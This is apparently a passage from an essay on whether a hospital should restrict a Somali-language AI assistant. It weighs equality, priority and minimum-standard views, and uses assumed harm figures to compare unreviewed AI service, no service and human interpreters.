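Some developers already limit their products to languages they consider ready. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* describes a health service that launched first in English in the United States. Microsoft writes that it wants everyone to be able to use the service confidently and will announce more languages "when ready", but it doesn't specify how well the service must perform in a language before launch.

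Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists eight languages, including English, that meet "performance thresholds for safety and helpfulness". Llama 4 supports 12. Llama 3.1 may produce text in other languages, and Meta lets developers train its models for them, but it strongly discourages developers from using Llama 3.1 for conversation in those languages without further work. Meta can't easily enforce this advice because anyone can download the models.

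Google has added languages in stages to AI Mode, which answers search questions with AI. When it added five languages, including Hindi and Korean, Google explained in *AI Mode is now available in five new languages around the world* that search requires "a nuanced understanding of local information" as well as translation. Google now also lists Somali, so a company can leave a language out at launch and add it later.

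Many services have only ever offered one or two languages, which attracts less attention than withdrawing a language. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2025) reports that few US hospital patient portals are accessible in multiple languages. A Somali speaker may therefore have no other online service to use if a hospital stops offering its AI assistant in Somali.

### Equality, priority and minimum standards

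Withdrawing the Somali version could leave Somali-speaking parents worse off than before and further behind English speakers, even though the versions still on offer would all work equally well.

A hospital could achieve real equality by making the English version worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit used this kind of case, known as the levelling-down objection, to challenge the idea that inequality is bad in itself. If inequality is bad in itself, Parfit argued, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, because it would remove an inequality between them and the blind. But it would benefit nobody, so it is hard to see how it could be better in any way.

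Some egalitarians reply that equality is only one value among several, and that levelling down is better in one respect but far worse overall. Parfit also noted that people may object to inequality because of how it came about, rather than because it is bad in itself. A public hospital that spends its money on English speakers and neglects everyone else treats people unfairly, but objecting to this does not imply that the English service should be worse.

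Parfit contrasted equality with the priority view, on which helping people matters more the worse off they are. A third approach is a minimum standard, which requires that everyone have enough. The three approaches can recommend different things. The numbers in this table are assumed and show how many parents in 100 would make a serious mistake:

| What the hospital does | English speakers | Somali speakers | Gap |
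|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both versions as they are | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Withdraws the Somali version | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Makes the English version worse | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Improves only the English version | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Adds a nurse line for Somali speakers | 4 | 6 | 2 |

On the priority view, the hospital should choose the nurse line over improving the English version. The nurse line prevents three mistakes per 100 among Somali speakers, and improving the English version prevents three per 100 among English speakers, but Somali speakers are worse off to begin with. The English improvement is still a benefit on this view. If equality were all that mattered, it would not be, and the hospital should make the English version worse instead.

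A minimum standard of at most six mistakes per 100 also favours the nurse line, since it is the only option in the table that meets the standard for both groups. The standard should apply to what happens to parents, not just to the services the hospital offers, because a hospital is responsible for its patients whether or not it offers an assistant. If the standard covered only those services, the hospital could comply by withdrawing the Somali version, even though withdrawal results in 20 mistakes per 100.

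A minimum standard also has a weakness, because it gives the hospital no reason to reduce the Somali service's mistakes from six to three. The priority view does give it a reason, and also helps it choose between options when none meets the standard.

### When is an unreviewed answer better than nothing?

Sometimes the hospital can't offer a nurse line or review answers, and has to choose between an imperfect service and none. The unreviewed service does less harm when:

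*e* × *u* × *H* < *N*

*e* is the share of outputs that contain a harmful error, and *u* is the share of those errors that the user can't catch. *H* is the harm each uncaught error does, and *N* is the average harm per user of having no service. The rule is for one output per user, so for someone who gets ten, the left side is about ten times as large. It also leaves out the small harm of catching an error and being left without an answer.

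Suppose the hospital is considering two Somali services. One reminds parents of appointments, and the other tells them whether a sick child needs emergency care. All of these numbers are assumed, with 10 points of harm for a missed appointment and 1,000 for a dangerous delay in treatment:

| | Appointment reminders | Emergency triage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors (*e*) | 5% | 5% |
| Errors the parent can't catch (*u*) | 80% | 90% |
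| Harm of each uncaught error (*H*) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harm per user with the service (*e* × *u* × *H*) | 0.4 | 45 |
| Harm per user with no service (*N*) | 2 | 20 |
| Result | Better than nothing | Worse than nothing |

The values of *N* for reminders and triage are based on the assumptions that 20% of parents would miss the appointment without a reminder and that 2% would wait too long without advice.

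The triage service fails because its errors would make 4.5% of parents wait too long, compared with 2% without it. The seriousness of emergencies isn't enough to rule it out, because a dangerous delay does the same harm whether it follows bad advice or no advice. Parents with no advice often go to hospital to be safe, and a fluent message that the child is fine takes away that caution. Reminders have no such drawback. Even with errors, they would leave far fewer parents missing their appointments.

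The result can therefore change with the setting. In a remote area where 10% of parents would wait too long without advice, *N* would be 100, and the same triage service would do less harm than no service.

Severity matters more when the hospital decides whether to pay for human review. Perfect review would prevent up to 45 points of harm for each triage user but only 0.4 for each reminder. Triage would need immediate review, so a nurse on the phone would be more useful than a translator who reviews messages the next morning.

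The rule also shows how much testing each service needs. Reminders are better than nothing as long as *e* is below 25%, and 11 outputs in a row without a harmful error would be good evidence of that. The limit for triage is about 2.2%, and equally good evidence that *e* is below it would take about 135 such outputs in a row. A hospital that can't run the larger test should not launch the triage service in Somali without a person to check it.

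### When AI replaces a person

Being better than no help is too low a standard if some parents would otherwise have had an interpreter. Suppose that, for questions about medicines, the average harm per parent is 5 points with an interpreter, 10 with the assistant and 20 with no help. Of 100 Somali-speaking parents, 80 would normally get an interpreter and 20 would get no help.

Without the assistant, the total harm is 800 points. If the hospital uses the assistant only for the 20 parents who would have had no help, the total falls to 600. If it uses the assistant for everyone, the total rises to 1,000. The assistant does more harm than good once it replaces the interpreter for more than 40 of the 80 parents.

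This could happen without anyone deciding to cut the interpreter service. The earlier study of bedside phones suggests that staff tend to use whatever help is easiest to reach. The hospital could reduce the risk by having the assistant offer an interpreter before it answers questions about medicines, and by keeping the interpreter budget separate from any savings on AI. Otherwise a manager might see fewer interpreter bookings, conclude that demand has fallen, and cut the service for the parents who still need it.

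Replacing a person isn't always bad. If the assistant takes over appointment reminders, interpreters have more time for consent forms and discharge conversations. The hospital should therefore consider patients' care as a whole, not only whether a person or a machine handled each task.

### When a limit excludes people by origin

Most people who need a service in Somali have Somali origins, so restricting it in Somali in practice restricts people by origin. Even with good safety reasons, the restriction can look and feel like exclusion, especially if a hospital gives English speakers the full service and Somali speakers no alternative. It may also create legal risk by singling out one language group.

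The best answer is to apply the same rule to every language, including English. Suppose the triage service makes harmful errors in 1% of its English answers and English-speaking parents miss 60% of them. The harm is then 6 points per user, so the service could pass in English and fail in Somali under the same rule. If it failed in English too, the hospital would have to restrict both versions. Using one rule doesn't remove the unequal effect, but Somali speakers can check the reason for the restriction, and the hospital would lift it if the service improved enough in Somali.

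The limit should also depend on the language of the conversation, not on who the person is. A hospital that blocks functions for everyone whose record lists Somali as their preferred language would also block a mother who chose to write in English. She may read English well enough for some purposes, and she should be the one to decide when she does.

Mukherjee and colleagues recommend that a system which can't reliably support a language should refuse openly and suggest an alternative, such as another language or a person. Suggesting English is useless to a parent who reads only Somali, so the hospital needs to offer a person. They also note that a model may understand a language much better than it can write it. The assistant could then still accept a Somali message and pass it to a nurse, with the original text for an interpreter to check. The parent would have to wait for the answer but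 could still ask in Somali.

Withdrawing a language can also make it harder to bring back. Without a Somali version, the hospital no longer sees what Somali speakers ask or where the assistant fails, and the provider has one fewer customer asking for better Somali. The hospital should therefore set a date to test the assistant in Somali again. Public hospitals could also put pressure on providers when they buy a system. CEPA, a policy research organisation, has published a proposal that public buyers require developers to invest in more languages. A single hospital has little influence over a large AI company, but a group of hospitals that serve Somali speakers could make better Somali a condition of their next contract.
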